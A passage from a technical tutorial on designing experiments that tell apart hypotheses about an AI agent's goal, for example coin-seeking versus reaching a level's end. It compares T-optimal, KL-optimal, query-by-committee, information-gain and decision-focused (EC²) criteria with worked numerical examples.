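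The evenly spaced design is 63% efficient by the formula for T(ξ), so it would need about 76 observations to match the T-optimal design with 48. It loses efficiency because a straight line can pass close to the cubic curve at both ends and miss badly only near the middle. The simulation does favor T-optimality in one respect, because the data came from exactly the kind of curve that the T-optimal design assumed.

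The loss from spreading tests evenly can be much larger. Mogalle and colleagues compare two models of how an enzyme's reaction rate rises with the concentration x of its raw material. In the Michaelis–Menten model, the rate is Vx/(K + x), which levels off. The modified model adds a term Fx, which keeps growing. When the modified model has V = 1, K = 1 and F = 0.1, the plain model fits it closely with V = 1.86 and K = 2.15. The T-optimal design puts 39% of the runs at a concentration of 0.386, another 39% at 2.596 and 22% at 5. The two curves differ by only 0.034 even at those concentrations. Equal shares at concentrations of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which they used as a starting point, have an efficiency of about 19%, so an experimenter would need about five times as many runs to match the T-optimal design.

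### Checking a design without comparing it to every other

There are infinitely many ways to divide runs among tests, so it helps to have a check that one of them is the best. The equivalence theorem supplies it. Let θ̂ be the rival's best fit to the design ξ*. If that best fit is unique, ξ* is T-optimal exactly when every available test x satisfies:

[f₁(x) − f₂(x, θ̂)]² ≤ T(ξ*)

T(ξ*) is the average misfit over the planned runs. If some test had a misfit above that average, moving a few runs to it would raise the score, so ξ* would not be the best design. Since no test exceeds the average, every test that the design uses must have a misfit equal to it.

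When the runs are split equally between "coin overhead" and "nothing overhead", q̂ is 0.5 and the misfits at the three levels are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.09. None exceeds the design's score of 0.09, so the design is optimal. Splitting the runs equally among all three levels is not optimal. The best fit is then q̂ = 0.533, and the misfits are 0.071, 0.004 and 0.111, with an average of 0.062. The last level's misfit is well above that average, so that level should get more runs.

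Even when a design fails the check, we can put a lower bound on its efficiency. Aletti, May and Tommasi (2014), in *KL-optimum designs*, recall a bound which implies that a design's efficiency is at least its score divided by the largest misfit of any available test. For equal thirds, this gives 0.062/0.111, or 56%, and the true efficiency is 69%. An investigator can stop searching once the lower bound reaches 99%, without knowing the optimal design.

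*Optimal discrimination designs* also proves that the highest achievable score equals the smallest worst-case misfit that any version of the rival can have across the available tests. In the example, q = 0.5 keeps every misfit at or below 0.09, while any other q leaves a larger one on some test. An investigator can therefore find the version of the wrong hypothesis with the smallest worst-case misfit, then note the tests where that misfit occurs, because an optimal design uses only those tests.

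### Finding the design step by step

With a finite set of tests, Mogalle and colleagues find the shares by keeping a list of versions of the rival and extending it:

1. Start with one version of the rival, for instance its best fit to equal shares.
2. Find the shares that make the smallest misfit over the listed versions as large as possible. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly.
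3. Fit the rival to those shares and add the result to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the score hardly improves.

The value from step 2 is a ceiling on the best possible score, because it allows for only some versions of the rival. Comparing it with the actual score shows how much there is left to gain. For the three levels, the calculation goes like this:

| Round | Share: coin overhead | Share: beside a pit | Share: nothing overhead | Best-fitting q | Score | Ceiling |
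|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.533 | 0.062 | |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.278 | 0 | 0.722 | 0.367 | 0.072 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.417 | 0 | 0.583 | 0.450 | 0.088 | 0.094 |
| 4 | 0.486 | 0 | 0.514 | 0.492 | 0.090 | 0.092 |

With only q = 0.533 on the list, the best plan puts every run at "nothing overhead", where that version fails worst. A right-mover with q = 0.2 then fits perfectly, so the first round looks like a step backwards. Once 0.2 is on the list, the next plan has to include a level where q = 0.2 fails. After four rounds the design is within 2% of the ceiling.

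Atkinson and Fedorov's original method is simpler. It repeatedly finds the test with the largest misfit and shifts some of the runs to it. But unhelpful tests lose their runs slowly. If the runs start in equal thirds and each step shifts the best possible amount, the pit level still has 26% of the runs after one step and 21% after two. Mogalle and colleagues saw the same slowness on larger problems. One problem had 135 candidate experiments for telling a partly reversible chemical reaction from an irreversible one. The original method took 2,819 seconds and theirs took 345. The optimal design used three of the 135 experiments and gave 97% of the runs to two of them. With only a few levels and goals, both methods are instant.

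### From squared differences to KL divergence

The squared difference between two means measures evidence properly when the noise is Gaussian with the same variance σ² everywhere. The KL divergence between two such distributions with means m₁ and m₂ is (m₁ − m₂)²/(2σ²) nats, so ranking tests by squared difference also ranks them by evidence. Hunter and Reiner's criterion and T-optimality both rely on this.

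Actions drawn from a stochastic policy don't behave that way, because an action with probability p has variance p(1 − p). Suppose a fifth test, E, puts the coin on a high ledge, which a coin-seeker climbs 15% of the time and an end-seeker 1% of the time. The squared difference is 0.02, half that of test C, but the exact information gain is 0.057 bits, about twice test C's 0.029. An end-seeker almost never climbs the ledge, so a few climbs are strong evidence of coin-seeking, whereas test C produces many coins under either goal. Unlike the problem with test D, this result doesn't depend on a tiny guessed probability.

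Unequal noise can make a T-optimal design useless. *Optimal discrimination designs* gives an example where the true curve is 8x³, the rival is a straight line, and the noise variance is 1/(1 − x²), which grows without limit toward −1 and 1. A T-optimal design that ignores the unequal noise places tests at −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1. The tests at the ends give no information, and a straight line passes exactly through the curve at the other two points, so the design's efficiency is zero. Designs that account for the unequal noise use points near ±0.38 and ±0.92.

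López-Fidalgo, Tommasi and Trandafir (2007), in *An optimal experimental design criterion for discriminating between non-normal models*, generalized T-optimality by replacing the squared difference with the KL divergence. A KL-optimal design maximizes:

KL(ξ) = min over θ of Σ wᵢ·D(P₁(xᵢ)‖P₂(xᵢ, θ))

P₁(x) is the whole distribution of outcomes in test x under the hypothesis treated as true, and P₂(x, θ) is the distribution under the rival. With Gaussian noise of constant variance, the criterion equals the T-criterion up to a constant factor. López-Fidalgo and colleagues focused mainly on continuous measurements and applied the criterion to the two enzyme models under log-normal and gamma distributions. But the definition works for any distribution, including one over a few discrete actions.

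When the outcome is one of two actions, with probability p under the true hypothesis and r under the rival, the divergence is:

D = p·log₂(p/r) + (1 − p)·log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − r)]

With more actions, there is one such term for each action. Aletti and colleagues give the two-way formula for logistic models, where p = e^η/(1 + e^η). The softmax rule with two options has this form, with η equal to β times the difference in value between the options. At the fork with β = 2.2, η is 2.2 for a coin-seeker and −2.2 for an end-seeker. The formula gives 1.76 in natural units, or 2.54 bits, matching the direct calculation for test B.

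The multi-way form doesn't need a numerical scale for the actions. In the corridor example, where the two means were equal, the KL divergence is 2.54 bits. Mogalle and colleagues extend T-optimality to several measurements by adding up their squared differences. An investigator could apply this by treating the three stopping places as three yes-or-no measurements. That removes the scale problem and gives the corridor a score of 0.96, but test E still scores lower than test C.

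The equivalence theorem in Tommasi (2024), *Optimally discriminating designs*, has the same form as before, with each test's divergence in place of its squared misfit. For the three jumping levels, the equal split between "coin overhead" and "nothing overhead" scores 0.278 bits per run. The divergences from q̂ = 0.5 are 0.278, 0.029 and 0.278 bits, so the design passes the check. Equal thirds score 0.192 bits, again an efficiency of 69%.

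### Treating one hypothesis as true

Both criteria require the investigator to choose one hypothesis as the truth and fix its parameters before running the tests. That is awkward when the tests are meant to determine which hypothesis is true. Aletti and colleagues list the unknown parameters and the asymmetry of KL divergence among the drawbacks of KL-optimality.

The choice of which goal to treat as true can change the whole design. The jumping example treated the coin-seeker as true. If the investigator instead treats the right-mover as true and fixes its jump rate at 0.2, the rival is the coin-seeker, which has no adjustable parameters. The T-optimal design then puts every run on "coin overhead", the plan that failed at the start. Among the first four tests, KL-optimality selects test B if the end-seeker is true and test D, which the Box–Hill bound also selected, if the coin-seeker is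 true.

When one hypothesis is nested within another, the investigator has to treat the richer one as true. Suppose one hypothesis is "the agent wants only the end of the level" and the other is "the agent wants the end and, to some unknown degree, the coin". If she treats the first as true, the second matches it in every test when the value of the coin is set to zero. Every design then scores 0 and, as Mogalle and colleagues point out, is trivially optimal. Treating the second as true requires her to assume a particular value for the coin, and her design will suit agents with that value best.

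The simulations in *Optimal discrimination designs* show how much power a T-optimal design can lose when its assumption is wrong. The T-optimal designs assumed that the curve differed from a straight line only by a cubic term. They were compared with a Dₛ-optimal design, which aims to estimate all the extra terms of the larger model precisely and, for polynomials, needs no assumption about their size. When the only extra term was quadratic, the Dₛ-optimal design always gave the more powerful test. When both terms were present, the ranking depended on their sizes.

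*Optimal discrimination designs* reports a second set of simulations, with sums of exponentials, that used T-optimal designs based on assumed parameters with one observation in fifty moved to a fourth location. These designs gave the most powerful test in two of the three cases reported in detail. In the third, one of the two Dₛ-optimal designs failed completely, and the other did slightly better than the T-optimal design for small effects. The evidence supports T-optimality when the assumptions about the true model are roughly right, but gives little reason to trust it otherwise.

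A T-optimal design for goal hypotheses can stay optimal even when the assumed probabilities are wrong. In the jumping example, the design depends only on which level makes a coin-seeker jump most and which makes it jump least. If the true probabilities were 0.5 and 0.3 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the same equal split would still be optimal, though the investigator would need nine times as many runs to reach the same power. The investigator can also avoid fixing every assumption in advance. *Bayesian optimum designs for discriminating between models with any distribution* (Tommasi and López-Fidalgo, 2010) averages the KL criterion over both directions and over the unknown parameters. Other versions guard against the worst case or update the parameters as data arrive.

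### Designs with very few tests

The three-level example ended with two tests and the enzyme example with three, and such small numbers are typical. *Optimal discriminating designs for several competing regression models* (2013), which extends T-optimality to longer lists of models, shows that there is always an optimal design with at most one more test than there are parameters to fit. With one unknown jump rate, two tests are therefore enough.

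If the rival has no adjustable parameters, one test is enough. The original four coin tests are an example, because each goal comes with fixed action probabilities. There is then nothing to minimize over, and both criteria become scores for single tests. T-optimality reduces to Hunter and Reiner's squared difference, and KL-optimality to the largest KL divergence. The two criteria have an advantage when something about the agent is unknown, such as its jump rate or the inverse temperature β.

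One test is sometimes enough to tell two models apart, even when the rival has adjustable parameters. Aletti and colleagues discriminate between two logistic models for a yes-or-no outcome, with a test setting x between 0 and 1. In the rival model, η = β₁x + β₂x², so at x = 0 it predicts a probability of 0.5 whatever its parameters are. The model treated as true has an extra constant, so it can predict a different probability at x = 0. The KL-optimal design puts every run at x = 0, the one setting where adjusting the rival makes no difference. Their algorithm reached this design in a few steps but then got stuck in a loop, because all the rival's parameter values fit equally well at x = 0. They fixed this by mixing in a small share of other tests.

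An investigator might reasonably hesitate to follow such a plan, because running one level a hundred times can't reveal that the predictions for it were wrong, or that the agent has a goal nobody listed. It also provides little information about anything else. In the exponential simulations, the T-optimal design estimated one decay rate with a mean squared error of 1.07, about twenty times that of the better Dₛ-optimal design.

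Several designs can share the highest T-score, so she can sometimes add tests without lowering it. For a straight line against the curve 1 + x + x³, *Optimal discrimination designs* finds a family of T-optimal designs. Atkinson and Fedorov's method returns a member with three points, which can't be used to estimate all the terms of the cubic curve. After 2% of its runs were moved to a fourth point, the error for the quadratic term was 0.055. Another member of the family, with four well-spread points, had an error of 0.016 and the same T-score as the original three-point design.

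The same freedom can help detect goals that nobody listed. Suppose a coin-seeker jumps with probability 0.2 when a worthless gem hangs overhead, just as it does when nothing is there. Moving half of the "nothing overhead" runs to a level with a gem leaves the score at 0.09. If the agent jumps at the gem as often as at the coin, the investigator will know that it isn't seeking coins in particular.

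## The case for disagreement: query by committee

T-optimality and KL-optimality require action probabilities for every goal at every level. With query by committee, the investigator instead gathers several goals that fit everything the agent has done so far, predicts what an agent with each goal would do in a proposed test, and runs the test on which the predictions differ. She doesn't have to calculate outcome probabilities or a posterior.

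Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed the method in *Query by Committee* (1992) for a learner that is trying to learn an unknown yes-or-no rule and can choose which example to ask about next. They argue that the amount of information an answer would give is a good guide to which example to choose. For most models this amount can't be computed, because the set of rules that still fit the data is too complicated, and training a model gives only one rule from that set. So they train several models on the same data, each a random pick from the rules that fit, and look for an example that half of them classify as positive and half as negative.

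### Why an even split halves the list

Suppose the investigator has eight equally probable goals, and each goal completely fixes what the agent does in each situation. If four goals would send the agent left and four would send it right, either choice eliminates four goals. Three tests that each split the remaining goals evenly leave one goal. If seven goals would send the agent left and one would send it right, the test will probably eliminate only one goal, and it yields 0.54 bits on average instead of 1.

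Query by committee finds the tests that split the goals most evenly without calculating information gain. If a share v of the goals predicts left, two goals picked at random disagree with probability 2v(1 − v). The expected information gain is the entropy of a v-to-(1 − v) split, because a deterministic agent adds no randomness. Both quantities are highest at v = 0.5 and fall symmetrically on either side, so they always rank two-outcome tests in the same order.

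A guessing game shows how much this helps. One player thinks of a number between 0 and 1, and the other guesses numbers and learns each time whether the target is higher or lower. After ten random guesses, the interval containing the target is still a sixth of the original range on average. Ten guesses that each halve the interval shrink it to about a thousandth. With a committee of two random candidates, guessing only numbers that fall between them gains 0.84 bits per guess on average, close to the maximum of 1.

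Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, turned the two-member version into a complete procedure:

1. Draw a situation at random from those that occur naturally.
2. Pick two hypotheses at random from those that still fit, and compare their predictions.
3. If the predictions agree, discard the situation and draw another.
4. If they differ, observe the true answer and drop every hypothesis that got it wrong.

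The procedure stops after a long enough run of agreement. With ten answers collected, a learner who accepts a 5% error rate and a 5% chance of failure can stop after 180 situations in a row without disagreement. Freund and colleagues proved that the error falls exponentially with the number of answers as long as the expected gain per answer stays above some positive minimum, and that this condition holds for perceptrons, which are simple linear classifiers. The learner's assumed prior doesn't have to be exactly right, as long as it differs from the actual prior by no more than a constant factor.

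They also describe a problem in which the committee does better than a learner who maximizes information. The learner has to find two thresholds, each between 0 and 1, and every question concerns one of them. Halving the range of either threshold yields 1 bit, so a learner who looks only at information may ask about the first threshold forever and never learn the second. A committee can't get stuck this way, because once the first threshold is nearly known, two random candidates rarely disagree about it, and most disagreements come from the second. Unlike expected information gain alone, committee disagreement reflects how often a situation comes up.

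This advantage depends on where the situations come from. If an investigator draws levels from the coin agent's training set, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" never disagree, so she will never find a query. Even when disagreements occur, they get rarer as the learner improves, and Seung and colleagues acknowledge that the time needed to find one grows in inverse proportion to the remaining error. Constructing situations avoids the wait but risks producing meaningless ones. Freund and colleagues recall that when Baum and Lang tried to train a network on handwritten characters with constructed queries, many of the queries were blends that contained no recognizable character. Similarly, if an investigator builds a very strange level, none of her candidate goals may yield a sensible prediction for it.

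### What the committee does with a random agent

All of these results assume that hypotheses make definite predictions and that the answers contain no noise, as Freund and colleagues acknowledge. They leave noisy and probabilistic cases open, but cite Dagan and Engelson's work on hidden Markov models as evidence that extensions can handle them. They also suggest that larger committees with "more refined definitions" of disagreement would help.

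When policies are stochastic, the investigator could measure disagreement between goals in several ways. She could count each goal's most likely action as its vote, draw one action at random from each goal's policy and check whether they differ, or measure how far each goal's full probability distribution is from the committee's average. McCallum and Nigam used the last measure, called KL divergence to the mean, for text classification in 1998. The table applies all three to the coin tests and adds uncertainty sampling, a popular method that uses no committee and picks the test with the least predictable outcome. The last row is a new test, a level where the coin and the end are in the same spot and ten equivalent routes lead there, so the agent picks a route at random under either goal.

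| Test | Likeliest actions | Sampled actions differ | Entropy of the outcome (uncertainty sampling) | Average KL to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two equivalent routes | tied | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0 |
| B: coin and end on opposite sides | differ | 0.82 | 1.000 | 0.531 |
| C: coin slightly off the path | differ | 0.52 | 1.000 | 0.029 |
| D: coin down a long detour | same | 0.30 | 0.610 | 0.169 |
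| Ten equivalent routes | tied | 0.90 | 3.322 | 0 |

If each goal votes for its most likely action, tests B and C get the same score, although a run of B is worth about eighteen times as much. Test D scores zero because a coin-seeker skips the detour 70% of the time, so its vote matches the end-seeker's. This method ignores evidence from actions that are unlikely under every goal but much more likely under one than under the others. It does work when the agent is equally reliable in every test, because every split vote is then worth the same.

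Sampling one action per goal uses more of the policy but still misranks the tests. In test B, the two sampled actions differ when both goals produce their usual action (0.9 × 0.9) or both produce their unusual one (0.1 × 0.1), which gives 0.82. In test A they differ half the time, because both are coin flips. A therefore outranks D, though only D can help the investigator tell the goals apart. With the ten routes, two agents choosing at random differ 90% of the time, so the uninformative test outranks even B.

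Uncertainty sampling fails for the same reason. With equal priors it can't choose between A, B and C, but only because the numbers are symmetrical. Suppose the investigator picks B first and the agent goes to the coin, which moves the posterior of H1 to 0.9. She can now predict B fairly well, so its outcome entropy drops to 0.68 bits, while A's stays at 1 bit. Among the first four tests, she therefore runs A. The outcome of A doesn't change the posterior, so she will keep picking A.

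### Taking the agent's randomness out of the score

Only the average KL to the mean ranks the tests correctly, and its values equal the expected information gains exactly. In test A and the ten-route test, each goal's distribution equals the average, so the divergence is zero however unpredictable the agent is. The match with expected information gain holds whenever committee members are weighted by their posterior probabilities, or when enough members are drawn from the posterior.

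Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues derived the same quantity in 2011 and called their method Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD). They rewrote the expected fall in entropy over the hypotheses as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. This is the second formula for expected information gain, so BALD always equals KL to the mean. The first term alone is uncertainty sampling, and subtracting the second removes the uncertainty due to the agent's own randomness.

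This removes much of the committee's original appeal, because the investigator again needs action probabilities. If she can simulate each goal but can't read off its probabilities, she can still make a rougher correction. She draws pairs of actions from the same goal as well as pairs with one action from each goal, then subtracts the average rate at which same-goal pairs differ from the rate at which mixed pairs differ. For test D, two actions from a coin-seeker differ 42% of the time and two from an end-seeker almost never do, which averages 0.21. Mixed pairs differ at a rate of 0.30, so the corrected score is 0.09. The same subtraction gives 0.64 for B, 0.04 for C, and zero for both A and the ten routes.

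With two outcomes, the corrected rate is exactly Hunter and Reiner's squared difference between the two probabilities, so it also undervalues rare but telling actions. Estimating it takes many simulated runs, because the corrected scores of A and C differ by only 0.04, and a single disagreement rate estimated from a hundred draws already has a sampling error of about 0.05.

### Choosing between two identical options

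Robot researchers made the same mistake while trying to learn what people want. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that shows a person two possible movements, asks which is better, and uses the answer to update its beliefs about the person's reward function. Here the person is the agent, and each question is a test.

Volume removal was a popular way to choose the questions. After each answer, the robot multiplies the prior probability of each candidate reward function by the probability that the candidate gave to that answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Volume removal selects the question expected to remove the most total probability before rescaling. If candidates are deterministic, the multiplication eliminates exactly those that predicted a different answer, so volume removal favors even splits, just as a committee does. If they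 aren't, volume removal also counts probability that every candidate loses equally. In test A, both goals drop from 0.5 to 0.25 whichever route the agent takes. This removes half the volume, but rescaling returns both goals to 0.5.

The expected volume removed is 1 − Σ P(o)², where P(o) is the probability of outcome o averaged over the hypotheses. This is also the chance that two committee members, drawn at random from the posterior, sample different actions. It is 0.5 for A, B and C, and 0.255 for D.

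Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with identical options maximizes this score. The result is right, but the printed proof contains an error. It squares each candidate's probabilities before averaging them, when it should average first and then square. The printed order would give test B a score of 0.18 instead of 0.5 and would contradict their own example, in which an uninformative question ties with a nearly perfect one. With K options, the sum of the squared averages is at least 1/K, and it equals 1/K when all the answers are equally likely on average, as they are when the options are identical. The score therefore can't exceed 1 − 1/K, and a question with identical options reaches that maximum. So does any other question whose answers are equally likely on average. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a later paper on the method, accordingly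 calls a question with identical options "a" global solution where the 2019 paper had "the", but it repeats the error in the proof.

People had used volume removal with some success, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the optimization. The search usually stops at a local optimum, and that question may give the robot more information than the global optimum would. But the questions still drift toward comparing nearly identical options. In their illustration, a robot learning how fast to move, from 0 to 10 meters per second, asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. This question would be ideal for a person who never made mistakes, because it halves the range, but a real person can't tell the two speeds apart.

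Expected information gain, the replacement for volume removal, gives identical options the lowest possible score. In simulations with 100 random reward functions on each of four tasks, the robot learned faster with information gain on all four. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers, averaging 2.8 to 3.5 per user depending on the task, compared with 5.1 to 6.0 under volume removal. Random questions led to only slightly more wrong answers than information gain did, so volume removal was worse than random selection at finding questions the simulated users could answer.

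Adding an "about equal" answer only partly fixed volume removal. With the setting used, two identical options still score 0.642, close to the maximum of 0.667.

The simulated users chose by the same softmax rule that the robot assumed, so these results can't show what happens if the rule is wrong. The user study is a better check, though it was small. Fifteen people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated tossing robot, and twelve answered questions about a real robot arm. Each person got fifteen questions from each method, shuffled together. They rated the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behavior the robot had learned from those questions.

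The 2019 paper claims that choosing the most informative question at each step is guaranteed to come close to the best possible sequence. The 2020 paper drops this claim because the proof needs a property that information gain lacks when each question depends on earlier answers. It adds that the corresponding guarantee for volume removal means little, since it concerns volume before rescaling.

Another way to avoid near-identical options is to build the question from the disagreement. *APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, includes a criterion that picks reward functions that differ, computes the best movement under each, and uses those movements as the options. An investigator could do the same with goals by working out what would best satisfy each one and putting those things at opposite ends of a fork. Test B is a level of this kind.

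### Is the split into noise and disagreement sound?

BALD divides the unpredictability of an outcome into the agent's randomness and the investigator's ignorance. Machine learning researchers now use the same division to report how much a model doesn't know. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue that the disagreement term is a poor measure of ignorance, though they don't dispute the mathematics.

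An investigator who has no idea how often an agent goes left at a fork might consider every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. The outcome then has 1 bit of entropy, and the formula attributes 0.28 bits to her ignorance and 0.72 to the agent's randomness. A second investigator is certain that the agent either always goes left or always goes right, and considers the two equally likely. The formula attributes the full bit to her ignorance, although she knows more than the first investigator. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that the ignorance term measures conflict between hypotheses, not lack of knowledge.

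Conflict is the right thing to measure when choosing tests. The second investigator learns everything from one run and the first learns very little, which matches their scores of 1 and 0.28 bits. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that Houlsby's group had a slightly different purpose: they wanted to learn which hypothesis is true. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) cites alternatives that other researchers have since proposed, including a variance-based measure and an "improved information-theoretic" one. A measure that works well for reporting ignorance may work badly for choosing tests. For instance, averaging the KL divergence between pairs of committee members, instead of between each member and the mean, gives the Box–Hill bound again, along with its preference for test D.

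Their second objection does affect investigators: the estimate of the agent's randomness depends on the committee, so a bad committee gives a bad estimate. Wimmer and colleagues trained sets of ten neural networks to classify images, then lowered the images' resolution, at one setting to 3 by 3 pixels. Accuracy fell sharply, but the networks' disagreement barely changed, and nearly all the added uncertainty was counted as noise. They also trained classifiers on rectangles and tested them on random polygons. A ten-network committee showed more of both kinds of uncertainty, while a committee built by varying a single network showed almost only disagreement. An investigator who trains a committee of agents, instead of writing down a list of goals, can't take low disagreement as proof that a test is useless.

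Even with a written list, the probabilities may mix the two kinds of uncertainty. In test C, a coin-seeker's 0.6 probability of collecting the coin could mean that any coin-seeker collects it on 60% of runs. Fifty runs would then point to the right goal more than 90% of the time. Or it could mean that 60% of coin-seekers always collect the coin and the other 40% never do, with the shares reversed among end-seekers. A single run gives 0.029 bits in both cases, but in the second case fifty runs still give only 0.029 bits, because every later run repeats the first.

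## The case for judging a test by the final decision

An investigator usually asks about an agent's goal for a reason, such as deciding whether to release the agent or retrain it, and some differences between goals don't matter to that decision. Suppose her list contains one coin-seeker and 99 right-movers, each with its own habit, such as jumping at gems or stopping at ladders. If she would retrain any right-mover, she has no use for runs that only show which right-mover she has.

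In *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, Daniel Golovin, Andreas Krause and Debajyoti Ray base a criterion on the final decision. To find the right decision at the lowest expected cost, the investigator groups her hypotheses by the decision each would lead her to make, then scores a test by the pairs of hypotheses from different groups that it separates.

### Where binary search wastes runs

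Golovin, Krause and Ray start with agents whose behavior never varies, so every outcome rules out the hypotheses that predicted something else. Generalized binary search, the standard method for this case, is volume removal applied to deterministic agents. The investigator runs the test she expects to eliminate the most probability per unit of cost. When each test has two possible outcomes, this method picks the same tests as expected information gain over the whole list of hypotheses.

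Generalized binary search works well when the tester needs to identify the exact hypothesis. With n hypotheses, its expected number of tests is at most on the order of log n times that of the best possible plan. Finding a plan with a fundamentally better guarantee is NP-hard.

Binary search can do badly when the researcher only needs to know which class the agent's goal belongs to. Suppose there are 100 equally probable hypotheses, one coin-seeker and 99 right-movers, and each has a level where only that agent reacts. The coin level answers her question in one run. But every level eliminates the same expected amount of probability, so binary search gives no reason to run the coin level first. If it comes last, she needs about 50 runs on average, which is n/2 times the optimum for n hypotheses. This doesn't depend on how ties are broken, because binary search would also leave the coin level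 until last if the coin-seeker were slightly less probable than each right-mover.

### Value of information

The most direct way to bring the decision in is to score a test by how much it should improve that decision. This score is the value of information:

1. Find the decision with the smallest expected loss under current beliefs.
2. For each possible outcome of the test, update the beliefs and find the smallest expected loss again.
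3. Average the losses from step 2 over the outcomes and subtract the average from the loss in step 1.

If naming the wrong goal has a loss of 1 and naming the right one a loss of 0, the value of information is the expected fall in the probability of error. Test B lowers that probability from 0.5 to 0.1, so it scores 0.4. Statisticians use the same 0–1 loss to choose experiments that discriminate between models. *Optimal Bayesian design for model discrimination via classification* (2018) calls the average loss the misclassification error rate. *An approach for finding fully Bayesian optimal designs using normal-based approximations* (2016) points out that minimizing this rate is the same as maximizing the expected posterior probability of the leading model.

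This criterion can make an investigator stop too early if she uses it to choose one run at a time. Suppose the agent goes to the coin on a first run of test B. A contrary second run would only bring the investigator back to even odds, which gives her no reason to change her answer. None of the other coin tests could change her answer in one run either. Every test therefore has a value of zero, and she stops with a 10% chance of error, although two more runs of B would have cut that to 2.8%. Expected information gain avoids this problem because a second run of B still has an expected gain of 0.21 bits.

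Comparing tests by their chance of error after a single run can also favor the wrong test. Test C, with the coin slightly off the path, leaves a 40% chance of error after one run. Test E, with the coin on a high ledge that an end-seeker hardly ever climbs, leaves 43%. But after thirty runs the error is about 14% with C and 4% with E. An investigator who can do thirty runs should calculate the error after all thirty, which she may have to estimate by simulation.

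### Tests that only work together

Expected information gain over the classes takes the decision into account and still rewards partial progress, but Golovin, Krause and Ray prove that it can fail too. Their proof uses abstract tests, but the same structure can arise with an agent in a maze.

Suppose the agent wants one of 64 objects, all equally probable, and there is a 50% chance that its left and right controls are reversed. The investigator cares only about which object it wants. She can use three kinds of level:

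- **Forks.** Half the objects are on the left and half on the right. There are six such arrangements, and an agent with working controls would reveal its object after all six.
- **A control level.** All 64 objects are on the left, so an agent that goes right has reversed controls.
- **Corridors.** A single object lies straight ahead, and the agent walks to it only if that is the object it wants.

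An investigator can identify the object the agent wants in seven runs by using the control level first and then the six forks. But if she chooses each run to maximize the expected information gain about the object, she will never start this way. The agent's controls may be reversed, so it goes left at a fork with probability 0.5 whatever it wants, and a fork has an expected gain of zero. The control level also gives no information about the object. A corridor has an expected gain of 0.12 bits, so she runs a corridor. If the agent ignores the object there, she faces the same choice with 63 objects left, and she continues running corridors, for about 32 runs on average.

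Choosing tests by value of information leads the tester down the same corridors. Golovin, Krause and Ray show that every greedy rule that depends only on class probabilities has this problem. If there are n hypotheses, counting each object once with working controls and once with reversed controls, such a rule can require at least n/(4 log₂ n) times as many tests as the best plan.

She could instead measure information over all 128 combinations of object and controls. A fork would then yield a full bit, and she would finish in seven runs. But for the list of 99 right-movers and one coin-seeker, this measure amounts to generalized binary search, which does not take the final decision into account.

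The corridor problem arises only when several tests share an unknown, such as the state of the controls. Chen, Hassani and colleagues (2015) proved in *Sequential Information Maximization* that if outcomes are independent once the goal is known, always choosing the test expected to reveal most about the goal comes close to the best plan. Their guarantee weakens as the noise grows, and with enough noise this greedy method can miss informative tests. Outcomes are independent in this way when each goal hypothesis fixes the action probabilities and every run has fresh randomness, but not when the agent's competence is unknown.

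### Cutting edges between classes

Golovin, Krause and Ray call their own method equivalence class edge cutting, or EC². It works like this:

1. Draw an edge between every two hypotheses that belong to different classes.
2. Give the edge between h and h′ the weight P(h)·P(h′).
3. For each possible outcome of a test, add up the weights of the edges it would cut. An outcome cuts an edge if it rules out at least one of the two hypotheses.
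4. Average over the outcomes, divide by the cost of the test, and run the test with the highest result.
5. Repeat until no edges are left. All the surviving hypotheses then call for the same decision.

The list of 100 has only 99 edges, all ending at the coin-seeker. The coin level cuts all of them whatever the agent does, while any other level cuts about two on average, so EC² selects the coin level first. With the 64 objects, a fork or the control level cuts 75% of the edge weight, because it eliminates half of the 128 combinations. A corridor cuts less than 5%, so EC² chooses forks and the control level and finishes in seven runs.

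Golovin, Krause and Ray prove that the expected weight a test cuts never increases as results come in, a property called adaptive submodularity. A greedy investigator can therefore safely ignore a test that is expected to cut no weight now, because it will still be worthless later. Information gain about the object lacks this property, since the gain from a fork rises from 0 bits to 1 once she knows the state of the controls.

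They used this property to derive a guarantee that the expected cost of EC² would be at most 2·ln(1/p) + 1 times the cost of the best plan, where p is the smallest prior probability of any hypothesis. For the 128 combinations, the factor is 10.7. The derivation relies on a general theorem about greedy methods from Golovin and Krause's *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010), but the proof of that theorem was wrong. In *Comments on the proof of adaptive submodular function minimization* (2017), Nan and Saligrama gave an example with five hypotheses and three tests in which the proof counts two of the hypotheses twice.

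Golovin and Krause replaced the factor with a larger one, (1 + ln Q)², where Q is the highest total score a plan can reach. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) disproved that bound too. In its example Q is 1, so the bound implies that the greedy plan is optimal, but the greedy plan costs at least 1.15 times as much as the best plan. A computer search found a case with a ratio of 1.3.

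Harris and Nagarajan cite a 2022 proof of a similar guarantee, with a factor of 4·(1 + ln Q). With equally probable hypotheses, Q is the number of edges, so the 64-object problem, which has 8,064 edges, gets a factor of 40. That is too loose to predict how many runs an investigator will need, but it rules out the kind of failure seen with binary search and information gain, where the number of runs relative to the best plan grows almost in proportion to the length of the list.

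Sometimes more than one decision would be acceptable for the same hypothesis. *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (2014) extends the approach to overlapping classes. Its example is a robot hand that needs to know an object's position only well enough to grasp it. Similarly, an investigator might accept either retraining an agent with a weak interest in coins or releasing it under supervision. She can stop testing as soon as one decision suits every remaining hypothesis.

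### Agents whose behavior varies

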